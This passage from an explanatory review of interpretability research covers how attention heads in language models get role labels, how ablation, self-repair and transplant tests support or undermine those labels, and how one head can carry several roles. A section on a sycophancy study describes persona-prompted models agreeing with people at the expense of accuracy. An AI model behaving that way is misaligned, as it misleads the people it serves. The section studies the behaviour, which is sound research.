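The first term measures how badly the gated model predicts the correct text y after each prompt x. In the second term, σ⁻¹ is the inverse sigmoid, clipped to a fixed range. It maps a gate near 1 to a large positive number and a gate near 0 to a large negative one.

Without the second term, a gate near 1 would be ambiguous. The head might help with the task, or it might have no effect, in which case training has no reason to move the gate. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from a shared starting point. A positive λ pushes every gate gently towards 1 and gives a matrix G⁺. A negative λ pushes every gate towards 0 and gives G⁻. A head that matters resists the push, while an irrelevant head follows it both times. In this invented example, the task is to name a country's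 currency:

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating: G⁻ | Interfering: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevant: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| L4H2 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| L6H1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

(The paper's running text prints the last formula with G⁺ and G⁻ swapped, which would give irrelevant heads a score near zero. Its table has the version above.)

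Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, 52.6% of heads had a facilitating score of at least 0.5 on mathematical reasoning, compared with 25.6% on syntax and 27.4% on common-sense questions. So at least a quarter of the heads must help with maths but not with syntax in a typical fit.

The classes were much less stable within a single task. The researchers repeated each fit with ten random seeds, and the table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

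| Task | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every fit | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Maths | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

In the syntax row, the two "at least one" figures add up to 127.7%. Apart from rare cases where a head gets both scores in the same fit, at least 27.7% of heads must have facilitated in one fit and interfered in another, on the same task in the same model. Nam and colleagues explain this by redundancy. The model contains several sets of heads that can each do the task, and a head's contribution depends on which others are active. A head that facilitates one task and interferes with another may therefore have changed class only because the two fits selected different sets.

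Even if a head keeps the same class across tasks and prompts, the class describes its effect, not its mechanism. L10H7 in GPT-2 small suppresses copying. This hurts on IOI, where the right answer is a repeated word, but helps after "All's fair in love and", so the same operation would probably get opposite classes. L10H2 would probably be classed as facilitating for both digits and web addresses, although it may do something different for each. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds which heads matter but doesn't show what those heads compute.

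A variant of the method compares two kinds of prompt for the same task. For example, the model has to give the plural of a word, either after ten worked examples or after a written instruction with one example. The researchers fitted one set of gates on five tasks to ruin performance on one kind of prompt and preserve it on the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task. When they targeted the instructions, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. When they targeted the examples, accuracy fell to 0% with examples and to 21% with instructions. Some of the heads that recognise a task are therefore specific to the kind of prompt, but on plurals the gates separated the two kinds well only when they targeted the instructions.

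### Heads grouped by the kind of question

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 570 reasoning questions into 3,402 subquestions and labelled each with one of eight functions chosen in advance, such as retrieval (finding information in the text), knowledge recall, calculation or inference. They recorded the heads' outputs while a model answered the subquestions, then trained a classifier to predict each subquestion's function from those outputs. They measured a head's importance for a function by how much its output contributed to the classifier's score for that function, so one head can be important for several functions.

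The number of heads per function depends on the cutoff used. For Llama-3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues report that inference has the smallest share of heads with an importance above 0.01, at 3.42%, or about 35 of 1,024. When they instead count the heads above the point where each function's ranking levels off, inference has 139 heads and calculation has 59.

A classifier can succeed for reasons that have little to do with a head's function, such as arithmetic questions containing more numbers than grammar questions. Ma and colleagues therefore also switched off the heads for each function, by scaling their outputs to almost zero, and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random heads. Switching off the heads for a function usually did more damage, but in Llama-3.2 3B, 80% of the calculation answers stayed close to the original without the calculation heads, compared with 70%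 without random heads.

The most useful test switched off the heads for one function and measured the effect on another. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed close to the model's original answer.

| Model | Heads switched off | Retrieval questions | Recall questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |
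| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more than removing the recall heads. The simplest explanation is that the model has to read a question before it can recall the answer, so heads that fetch information from the text do the same job in both tasks. The effect did not appear in Qwen3-8B on this measure, although another measure of similarity fell.

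These results show specialised groups of heads with some overlap between them. They don't show that any head has two roles, because "retrieval" and "inference" name kinds of question, and one attention operation could serve several kinds.

### Three forms of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied much more similar behaviours, all forms of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They used system prompts to give Google's Gemma-2-9B-it three personas that agree for different reasons: to keep a relationship warm, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Each persona, and a neutral one for comparison, responded to the same 948 situations.

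The paper's abstract describes the three personas as relying on "distinct attention circuitry", but the results show mostly shared heads. The researchers deleted the output of 96 heads, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. They called a head selective for a persona if deleting it affected that persona more than 1.5 times as much as it affected the other two on average. Of the 96 heads, 26 were selective for the warm persona and none were selective for the other two. Two heads in layer 22, L22H10 and L22H11, seemed to form a hub that all three personas use.

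The 26 selective heads may say less about specialisation than about the warm persona. These are the effects for four heads in layer 22:

| Head | Warmth | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H1 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| L22H9 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| L22H10 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| L22H11 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

Deleting any of the four heads changes the warm persona's predictions more than those of the other two personas. This is true even of L22H1, which the paper treats as a general head. On these rounded figures, deleting L22H10 affects the warm persona twice as much as it affects the other two on average, so even a hub head would count as selective. The warm persona's predictions may just be easier to disturb. All the effects are also small, and deleting ten important heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of deleting a whole layer's output.

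The hub heads L22H10 and L22H11 could be giving general support. Jain and colleagues treat them as carrying information specific to sycophancy, because deleting either one had roughly 7 to 12 times the effect of replacing its output with an average. But if that ratio is as they define it, it suggests general support, since the average was a good substitute for the real output.

Under all three personas, L22H10 attends more to the persona description and writes a weaker signal than it does under the neutral persona, by nearly the same amount each time. The personas seem to share one operation. L26H12's attention shifted more than any other head's, but removing the head barely changed the output. Its attention probably reflects the persona without helping to produce the behaviour, so a change in attention between two prompts is weak evidence of a change in role unless the output depends on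 that change.

### Changing the order of the prompt

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changes only the order of a prompt's content, whereas personas change the content itself. Its prompts state facts, such as "A is True, B is False", and ask whether an expression such as "A and B" is true. One version gives the facts first and the other the expression.

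For each version, they selected the heads whose ablation most reduced the model's support for the right answer, then sorted them by attention pattern into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads attend within a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the words "True" and "False".

| Model | Order | Splitting | Transmission | Fact retrieval | Total |
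|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Facts first | 66 | 129 | 175 | 370 |
| Qwen3-8B | Expression first | 116 | 114 | 167 | 397 |
| Qwen3-14B | Facts first | 87 | 169 | 217 | 473 |
| Qwen3-14B | Expression first | 170 | 142 | 200 | 512 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Facts first | 119 | 106 | 98 | 323 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Expression first | 139 | 146 | 92 | 377 |
| Mistral-7B | Facts first | 118 | 99 | 97 | 314 |
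| Mistral-7B | Expression first | 123 | 109 | 75 | 307 |

In both Qwen models, putting the expression before the facts nearly doubled the number of splitting heads. Chen and colleagues report totals but not which heads changed label, so we can't tell whether any head switched from one role to another. In Qwen3-8B, at least 50 heads are splitting heads only when the expression comes first, but all of them may have been unselected for any role when the facts came first.

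A head can also change label without changing much. The classifier computes a score for each role from six statistics about the head's attention and assigns the role with the highest score. If all the other statistics are average, the two relevant scores reduce to

$$\text{fact retrieval} = f - 0.15\,b \qquad\qquad \text{splitting} = b - 0.10\,f$$

where f measures attention to the truth values and b measures attention to the boundaries between clauses, both relative to the other heads. Suppose a head has f = 0.90 and b = 0.80 when the facts come first. It scores 0.78 for fact retrieval and 0.71 for splitting, so it is a fact-retrieval head. If the new order changes f to 0.85 and b to 0.95, the scores become 0.71 and 0.87, and it is a splitting head. It attends to both kinds of token in both versions, and a system that allowed two labels would have given it the same pair each time.

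The prompts also differed somewhat, because Chen and colleagues used only those that a model answered correctly both before and after they changed a fact. For Qwen3-8B, this left 15,087 prompts with the facts first and 10,778 with the expression first. This selection could explain some of the difference in the counts.

The ablations support the three roles in the Qwen models. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, removing the top eight heads of each role reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.24 for fact retrieval, 0.34 for transmission and 0.09 for splitting. Removing eight random heads had almost no effect, but this was a weak control because the random heads came from outside the set the researchers had selected as important.

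In Llama-3.1 8B, removing eight heads of any role reduced accuracy to about the same level, so the ablations couldn't distinguish the roles. Mistral-7B was sensitive even to the removal of random heads.

The order of processing did stay the same in all four models. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in later layers and the question in still later ones, regardless of their order in the prompt. A model's overall procedure can therefore stay the same while the labels of its individual heads change.

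### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The clearest evidence that heads change roles comes from comparing versions of a model during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied induction heads and function-vector heads, both of which researchers have credited with a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. Researchers use the outputs of these heads to build a function vector, which is a summary of a task such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples.

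To measure how much a head carries the task, Yin and Steinhardt first average its output over many prompts with ten correct examples each. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "tall" and "big" with "cold". The model can no longer tell what the task is. Finally, they replace the head's output with the average from the correct prompts and see how much the probability of the right answer rises:

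$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y is the right answer, a is the head's output, and āᵗ is its average on task t. If the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 12%, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. The scores are averaged over 37 language tasks. Induction is measured with the usual test on repeated random tokens.

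One study compared attention heads' induction and function-vector scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads for each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. In most models, though, the top function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, while the top 2% is about 20 heads.

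This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, the models got worse at learning from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing high-scoring induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads did only about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage. So most of the apparent effect of induction heads on these tasks came from heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads.

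The result also depends on the definition of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the fall in prediction error over the course of a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. There is therefore evidence for calling either kind "the in-context learning heads".

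Yin and Steinhardt then followed the heads through training. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed from function-vector to induction. They speculate that induction is easier to learn and helps the model find the more effective function-vector mechanism.

This is a change in the same heads on the same tests, unlike a shift in the number of labels. On repeated random tokens, a head that used to attend to the induction target now attends to it less, and its output carries more information about the task. But training changed the weights in between, so the result doesn't show that a head in a finished model switches from one prompt to the next between induction and carrying task information.

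The heads that rank in the top 2% for both scores are better candidates for having two roles in a finished model, but even they could be doing one thing. The pattern-matching head that Olsson and colleagues found passes the induction test. On a list of word pairs, such a head would collect the earlier answers, and later layers could infer the task from them. Yin and Steinhardt measured induction by attention and function vectors by their effect on the answer, so we can't tell from their scores whether these heads perform one loose operation or two separate ones.

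## Testing a label by intervention

A role label usually includes a claim that the head's output changes the model's predictions. Researchers can test this claim by removing the output, restoring it after removing it, or copying it into the model's run on another text. Each intervention supports a different conclusion.

If removing the invented "currency head" L5H3 makes "yen" less likely after the prompt "Japan pays in", the prediction depends on something the head writes. That could be the currency or a signal that a noun comes next. Restoring the head's original output at one position at a time shows which positions the prediction depends on. To find out what the output contains, a researcher could run the model on "Mexico pays in" and swap in L5H3's output from the Japan prompt. If the prediction changed from "peso" to "yen", the output would carry something specific to Japan.

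Ablation measures a head's importance rather than the function its label describes. A head with a clear function can look unimportant because other parts of the model make up for its loss.

### Repair after the loss of the name movers

GPT-2 small does almost as well on IOI sentences without its three name movers. McDougall and colleagues traced part of this self-repair to the negative heads and part to the backup heads, which respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

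| Later heads | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After the name movers' removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit | Attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less |
| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" | Attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit |

To measure how much each head contributes to the repair, they compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. If C is the set of components after the name movers, the share of the repair due to component c is:

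$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C}(y_i - x_i)}$$

Suppose an invented model has three heads after its name movers:

| Head | Before (x) | After (y) | Change | Share of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| First backup head | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Second backup head | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% |

The negative head supplies 40% of the repair even though it still opposes the right answer. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the repair on IOI sentences, and McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of that to copy suppression.

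The signal that suppresses the backup heads is harder to explain. It must be something in the earlier heads' output other than the unembedding vector for "Mary", even though name movers raise that logit. When McDougall and colleagues removed this vector's direction from the change that the ablation makes to later heads' queries, most backup heads responded much as before.

Negative heads can also compensate for one another. If L10H7 doesn't suppress a token, the model is still predicting it at layer 11, where L11H10 suppresses it instead. This compensation accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error. Ablating L10H7 alone can therefore make copy suppression look less important to the model than it is.

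### Measuring repair beyond one task

A head's direct effect on a logit is how much the logit would change if the head's output changed and everything else stayed fixed. Its total effect also includes the response of later layers. Removing a head might also disrupt the layers that depend on it, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most prompts and layers. They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's top prediction. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the logit of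 the top prediction, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so there must be at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the Pile for the Pythia models. They defined self-repair as the difference between the total and direct effects of an ablation:

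$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. It found self-repair, in which later layers make up for a removed head, for many heads in the later layers of several models. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, even for one head. Sometimes the model did better without a head that had been raising the correct logit. An average such as "later layers make up for 70% of this head" may therefore be a poor guide to any particular prediction.

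### Repair that no component carries out

Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm, the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes its logits. It divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head's output often makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except this rescaling, Rushing and Nanda derive:

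$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output.

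Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they advise against reading the figure precisely. (They also give 30% as a share of the repair itself, which is a smaller amount whenever the repair is partial.)

This effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the scaling factor fell on every token when researchers replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% of tokens when they replaced it with an average, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output from other text. They recommend avoiding zeros or keeping the scaling factor fixed during the ablation.

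Another part of the repair comes from neurons in MLP layers that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved depend on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten contributing most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

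### Effects on ablation scores and labels

Ranking heads by the damage their removal causes places both name movers and backup heads too low, because the backups compensate when the name movers are removed and do little while the name movers are working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers changed the margin between the right and wrong names by 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Removing the name movers and all eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

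Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once without the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

Here z₀ is the intact model's logits, z_S is the logits with the set S (the name movers) removed, and adding u to the subscript means that head u is removed too. The function 𝓔 measures the size of a change in the logits, giving more weight to likely tokens. This method should not classify L10H7 as a backup head. Its contribution to the right answer rises when the name movers are removed, but only because it suppresses that answer less, so removing it should then have a smaller effect than in the intact model.

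The table shows how well different rankings separate the eight backup name movers from the other 133 heads. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Basis for the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
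| Size of the ablation effect without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |

The last result is less surprising than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had also found the eight heads by removing the name movers. A score computed much as in their original method reaches 0.971. But the ranking depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and with those sets the score fell to about 0.40.

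Self-repair also weakens the distinction between "name mover" and "backup name mover". Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads move names on ordinary text, without any ablation. The backup heads also started moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. The two groups seem to share a role but differ in when they act, which depends partly on their order in the model.

These distortions affect some labels more than others. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models don't seem to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads. They also argue that partial repair rarely changes which heads belong in a circuit, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. The risk is greater for borderline heads and for classes based on the size of an effect. For instance, the classes that Nam and colleagues assigned with causal head gating often changed from one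 fit to the next.

### When an ablation damages several behaviours

Ablating a polysemantic head removes all its roles at once, but the damage shows up only on the tasks that the researcher tests.

Testing more tasks helps, but the results are still ambiguous. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, used eight tasks that involve finding facts in companies' financial filings. In each of three models, removing the heads that mattered most for one task hurt performance on many of the other tasks. These heads could have several roles, but the tasks all require finding information in a long text, so one shared operation would explain the result more simply.

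Some researchers try to avoid the problem by looking for selective heads, which matter much more for one task than for others. A common selectivity score is the damage that removing a head does to the task of interest, minus the largest damage it does to any other task. Suppose removing L5H3 lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.40 on currency prompts and 0.38 on split words. Its selectivity for currencies is only 0.02, so the test would reject it even though it has a role in both tasks. The test would also reject a head that supplies something every task needs. Because the test favours single-role heads, its results can't show how common they are.

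### Four tests for one head

Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, used a selectivity screen as the first of four tests. He posted the paper in June and revised it in August. Its target is a claim such as "this head represents addition", which researchers often base on the first three kinds of evidence below:

1. **Selective necessity:** removing the head damages one kind of task much more than others.
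2. **Linear decodability:** a simple classifier can identify the requested computation from the head's output.
3. **Same-prompt repair:** after the ablation, putting back the head's original output at certain positions restores the model's performance.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** the head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation makes the model carry out that computation on a prompt that asks for another.

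The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Quirke wrote 25 questions for each of five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. A sixth family, made up of factual questions, served as a control.

For each model and family, he selected up to five heads by selectivity. In 13 of the 18 combinations, removing the selected heads clearly did more damage to the chosen family than to any other. But in Mistral, removing L0H29 lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.877 on arithmetic and by 0.876 on another family. That head is in the first layer, and every later layer can use its output, so it seems more likely to provide general support than to have two separate roles.

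In the second test, a classifier identified a question's family from the combined output of a set of five selected heads, with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93 depending on the model and family. This shows that the output contains information about the family, but later layers may not use it.

For the third test, Quirke restored the head's output at the prompt positions and the answer positions separately, and measured the fraction of the damage each repaired. A fraction near 1 means the model performs as if it had not been damaged. For Llama's L0H5 on number properties, restoring the prompt positions repaired 1.00 of the damage and restoring the answer positions repaired −0.02. For Qwen's L23H12 on arithmetic, the fractions were 0.02 and 1.00, so that head matters only while the model is producing its answer. Heads that matter in the prompt are better candidates for storing which computation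 to do.

### Time arithmetic, step by step

Suppose the transfer test uses the source prompt "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" and the target prompt "What time is it 3 hours before 2:00?" The answers are 5:00 and 11:00. The researcher replaces a head's output on the target prompt with its output on the source prompt. If the source output carries the instruction to add, the model's answer should move towards 5:00.

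A rise in the score of 5:00 isn't enough, because the transplant brings other information about the source prompt with it. Quirke therefore compares it with three controls:

- In the same-computation control, the source also asks for an earlier time but is worded differently. The transplant can't change the computation, so any movement comes from the change of context.
- In the same-answer control, the source asks for a different computation with the same answer, such as "What time is it 9 hours after 2:00?" This reveals effects that come from the answer's wording or from the context.
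- In the same-prompt control, the head receives its own output from the target prompt, which should change nothing.

To pass, a transplant has to move the scores more than the controls do and change which candidate answer ranks first.

L0H0 ranked first in the screen on clock times in Qwen. Restoring it over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from its removal, so it passed the first three tests. Transplanting its output from an addition prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, multiplying the probability by about 3.4. Without controls, this would look like strong evidence that L0H0 carries the instruction to add.

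The same-computation control raised the log-probability by 1.338, which multiplies the probability by about 3.8. The transplant therefore had a slightly smaller effect when it changed the computation than when it didn't. The probabilities of impossible and wrongly formatted answers rose along with that of the source answer. The head seems to carry broad information about the source prompt, which fits its position in the first layer. A head there reads only the tokens themselves, so it can pass on the word "after" but not the result of processing the question.

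The other heads that passed the repair test on the prompt did no better:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired on the prompt | Effect of the transplant on the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, number properties | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
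| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | Controls moved about as much |

Two sets of five heads in Mistral also failed. No head that Quirke tested passed all four tests.

### Could the test have found a transfer?

A negative result is informative only if the method can detect the effect when it exists. Quirke checked this in Qwen with a function vector known to carry a task. On comparison prompts that didn't state the task clearly, adding the vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. On prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite, the success rate stayed at zero.

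The transfer tests on heads all use prompts that state a different computation. A vector that does carry a task failed under that condition, so a head that carries one could also fail these tests.

The other positive control was a tiny model trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model stored the choice of operation compactly in the residual stream. Changing that state made the model switch operations in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the most effective random change of the same size. The other two runs formed no strong compact state, so the method couldn't be tested on them. The successful run shows that a transplant can override an explicit instruction, but only in one toy model and for the residual stream rather than a single head.

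Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and 25 questions from fixed templates is a small sample. He didn't test whether MLP layers or groups of components outside the selected heads hold the missing state. His screen also replaces outputs with zeros, the kind of ablation most affected by rescaling. It measures heads one at a time in the intact model, so it could have missed heads whose loss the rest of the model compensates for.

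### Roles that don't transfer

A head's label can be right even if transplanting its output into another prompt doesn't reproduce the labeled function there. An induction head applies a rule stored in its weights. In the "Zorvan" text, its output at the second "Zor" is information about "van". Transplanting that output into a text about trains would make "van" more likely there, but it wouldn't make the model do induction. The label would still be right because it describes how the head turns its input into its output.

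The same goes for L10H7. Its output after "All's fair in love and" lowers the logit of "love". Transplanting that output into a text where no earlier layer had predicted "love" would do nothing useful. Failing Quirke's fourth test would be a serious problem for a label like "addition head" if the label means that the head stores the choice of operation, but it is only weak evidence against a label for an operation that the head performs on whatever input it receives.

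Quirke also accepts weaker, local descriptions. He describes L23H12 as supporting the right answer while Qwen is producing it, and some of the heads in Llama and Mistral as helping the model process the prompt. He warns against turning these descriptions into general classes before they hold in more models and tasks. Even the local descriptions need care, because in a wider test, removing heads from Qwen's arithmetic set caused about as many errors on a control family, mostly clock times, as on arithmetic.

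Weaker tests can still mislead, because a head that gives general support can pass them too. If later layers need a constant vector from L5H3, removing the head will damage the model and restoring it will repair the damage, whatever the prompt is about. For L10H7, researchers also have evidence of what the head attends to and what it writes, which supports the label much more than the ablation does.

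A transplant can also support a narrower claim. Wang and colleagues' swapped-name experiment showed that S-inhibition heads pass on where the repeated name first occurred, which removing the heads could not have revealed. But both sentences had the same layout, so the result doesn't show that the signal would work in all text.

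## How one head can carry several roles, and how roles are counted

A head's fixed weights can produce unrelated outputs for different texts because its QK and OV matrices can each be a sum of simpler matrices, with one term per role. Transplanting the head's output shows what it wrote for one text, but doesn't reveal this mechanism.

### One pair of matrices, two roles

The invented head L5H3 has one role with countries and another with split words. Four directions in the residual stream are enough to build it:

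- q₁ is present at the current token if the text is about payment.
- q₂ is present if the current token is a later piece of a split word.
- k₁ is present at an earlier token if that token is a country.
- k₂ is present if the earlier token can begin a longer word.

All four have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The head writes in two more directions: c raises the logits of words associated with the country, and e raises the logits of likely word endings. The matrices are:

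$$W_{QK} = 4\,q_1k_1^\top + 4\,q_2k_2^\top \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = c\,k_1^\top + e\,k_2^\top$$

A pair of tokens scores 4 if q₁ is paired with k₁ or q₂ with k₂, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the softmax of these scores for four short texts, with the last token as the current one. The tokenizer splits "interchange" into "inter" and "change", and the first piece of "Nigerian" is "Niger".

| Text | Present at the current token | Attention | The head writes |
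|---|---|---|---|
| Japan pays in | q₁ | 0.96 on "Japan" | 0.96c |
| parts are inter·change | q₂ | 0.95 on "inter" | 0.95e |
| Japan pays inter·change | q₁ and q₂ | 0.49 on "Japan", 0.49 on "inter" | 0.49c + 0.49e |
| Niger pays in | q₁ | 0.96 on "Niger" | 0.96c + 0.96e |

On "Japan pays in", L5H3 is a pure country head, and on "parts are interchange" it is a pure word-ending head.

The last two rows show two ways the roles interfere. In "Japan pays interchange", both terms of the QK matrix are active and compete in the softmax, so each role runs at half strength. In "Niger pays in", the head attends to "Niger" because it is a country, but the OV circuit's output does not depend on which QK term drew the attention. The OV circuit therefore reads everything it can from "Niger" and raises "ian" after "in", where it makes no sense.

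Real directions are rarely at exact right angles. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah worked out how much two weights interfere when the features they connect overlap. The interference is the product of the overlaps on the two sides, which for L5H3 is (q₁·q₂)(k₁·k₂). If both overlaps were 0.3, a payment term that should score 0 on a split word would score 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, which has little effect after the softmax. Two roles can share a direction on one side without interfering in the scores, as long as their directions on the other side are at right angles.

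A single head has room for many roles. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head whose QK matrix has rank r (r independent terms) can attend to more than r different subspaces if the directions involved are nearly at right angles. In GPT-2 small, r is at most 64. The argument is a hypothesis about what training does, not a count of the subspaces that trained heads use.

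### Why training might favour sharing

Suppose the country role is useful at 2% of positions in ordinary text and the word-ending role at 5%. If they occur independently, both are useful at 0.1% of positions. Putting them in one head would then spoil about one in 20 uses of the country role and one in 50 uses of the word-ending role. A head with only the country role would be unused at 98% of positions, so a model with more useful operations than heads can add an operation with only a small loss. The loss grows as the roles become more common or occur together more often, so one would expect the most useful operations to get heads of their own.

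That is the reasoning behind attention head superposition, but a polysemantic head doesn't prove that superposition is occurring. Superposition requires more operations than heads. A model with 144 heads and only 100 operations could still put two operations in L5H3 and leave other heads idle, because one head can perform both and the training loss doesn't reward giving each operation its own head. A head can also look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the right concept. A head that attended to whales, bats and people would seem to have three roles to someone who had never heard of mammals.

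Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many operations the model needs. Nobody knows that for a language model, so researchers turned to toy models in which they choose the operations.

### Skip-trigrams spread over heads

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described the first of these models in Anthropic's May 2023 notes. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than by chance. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "keep … at → bay", which predicts "bay" when the current token is "at" and "keep" occurred earlier. All the rules started from the same earlier token, but the correct prediction depended on the current one. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call such rules OV-incoherent because the OV circuit acts only on the earlier token.

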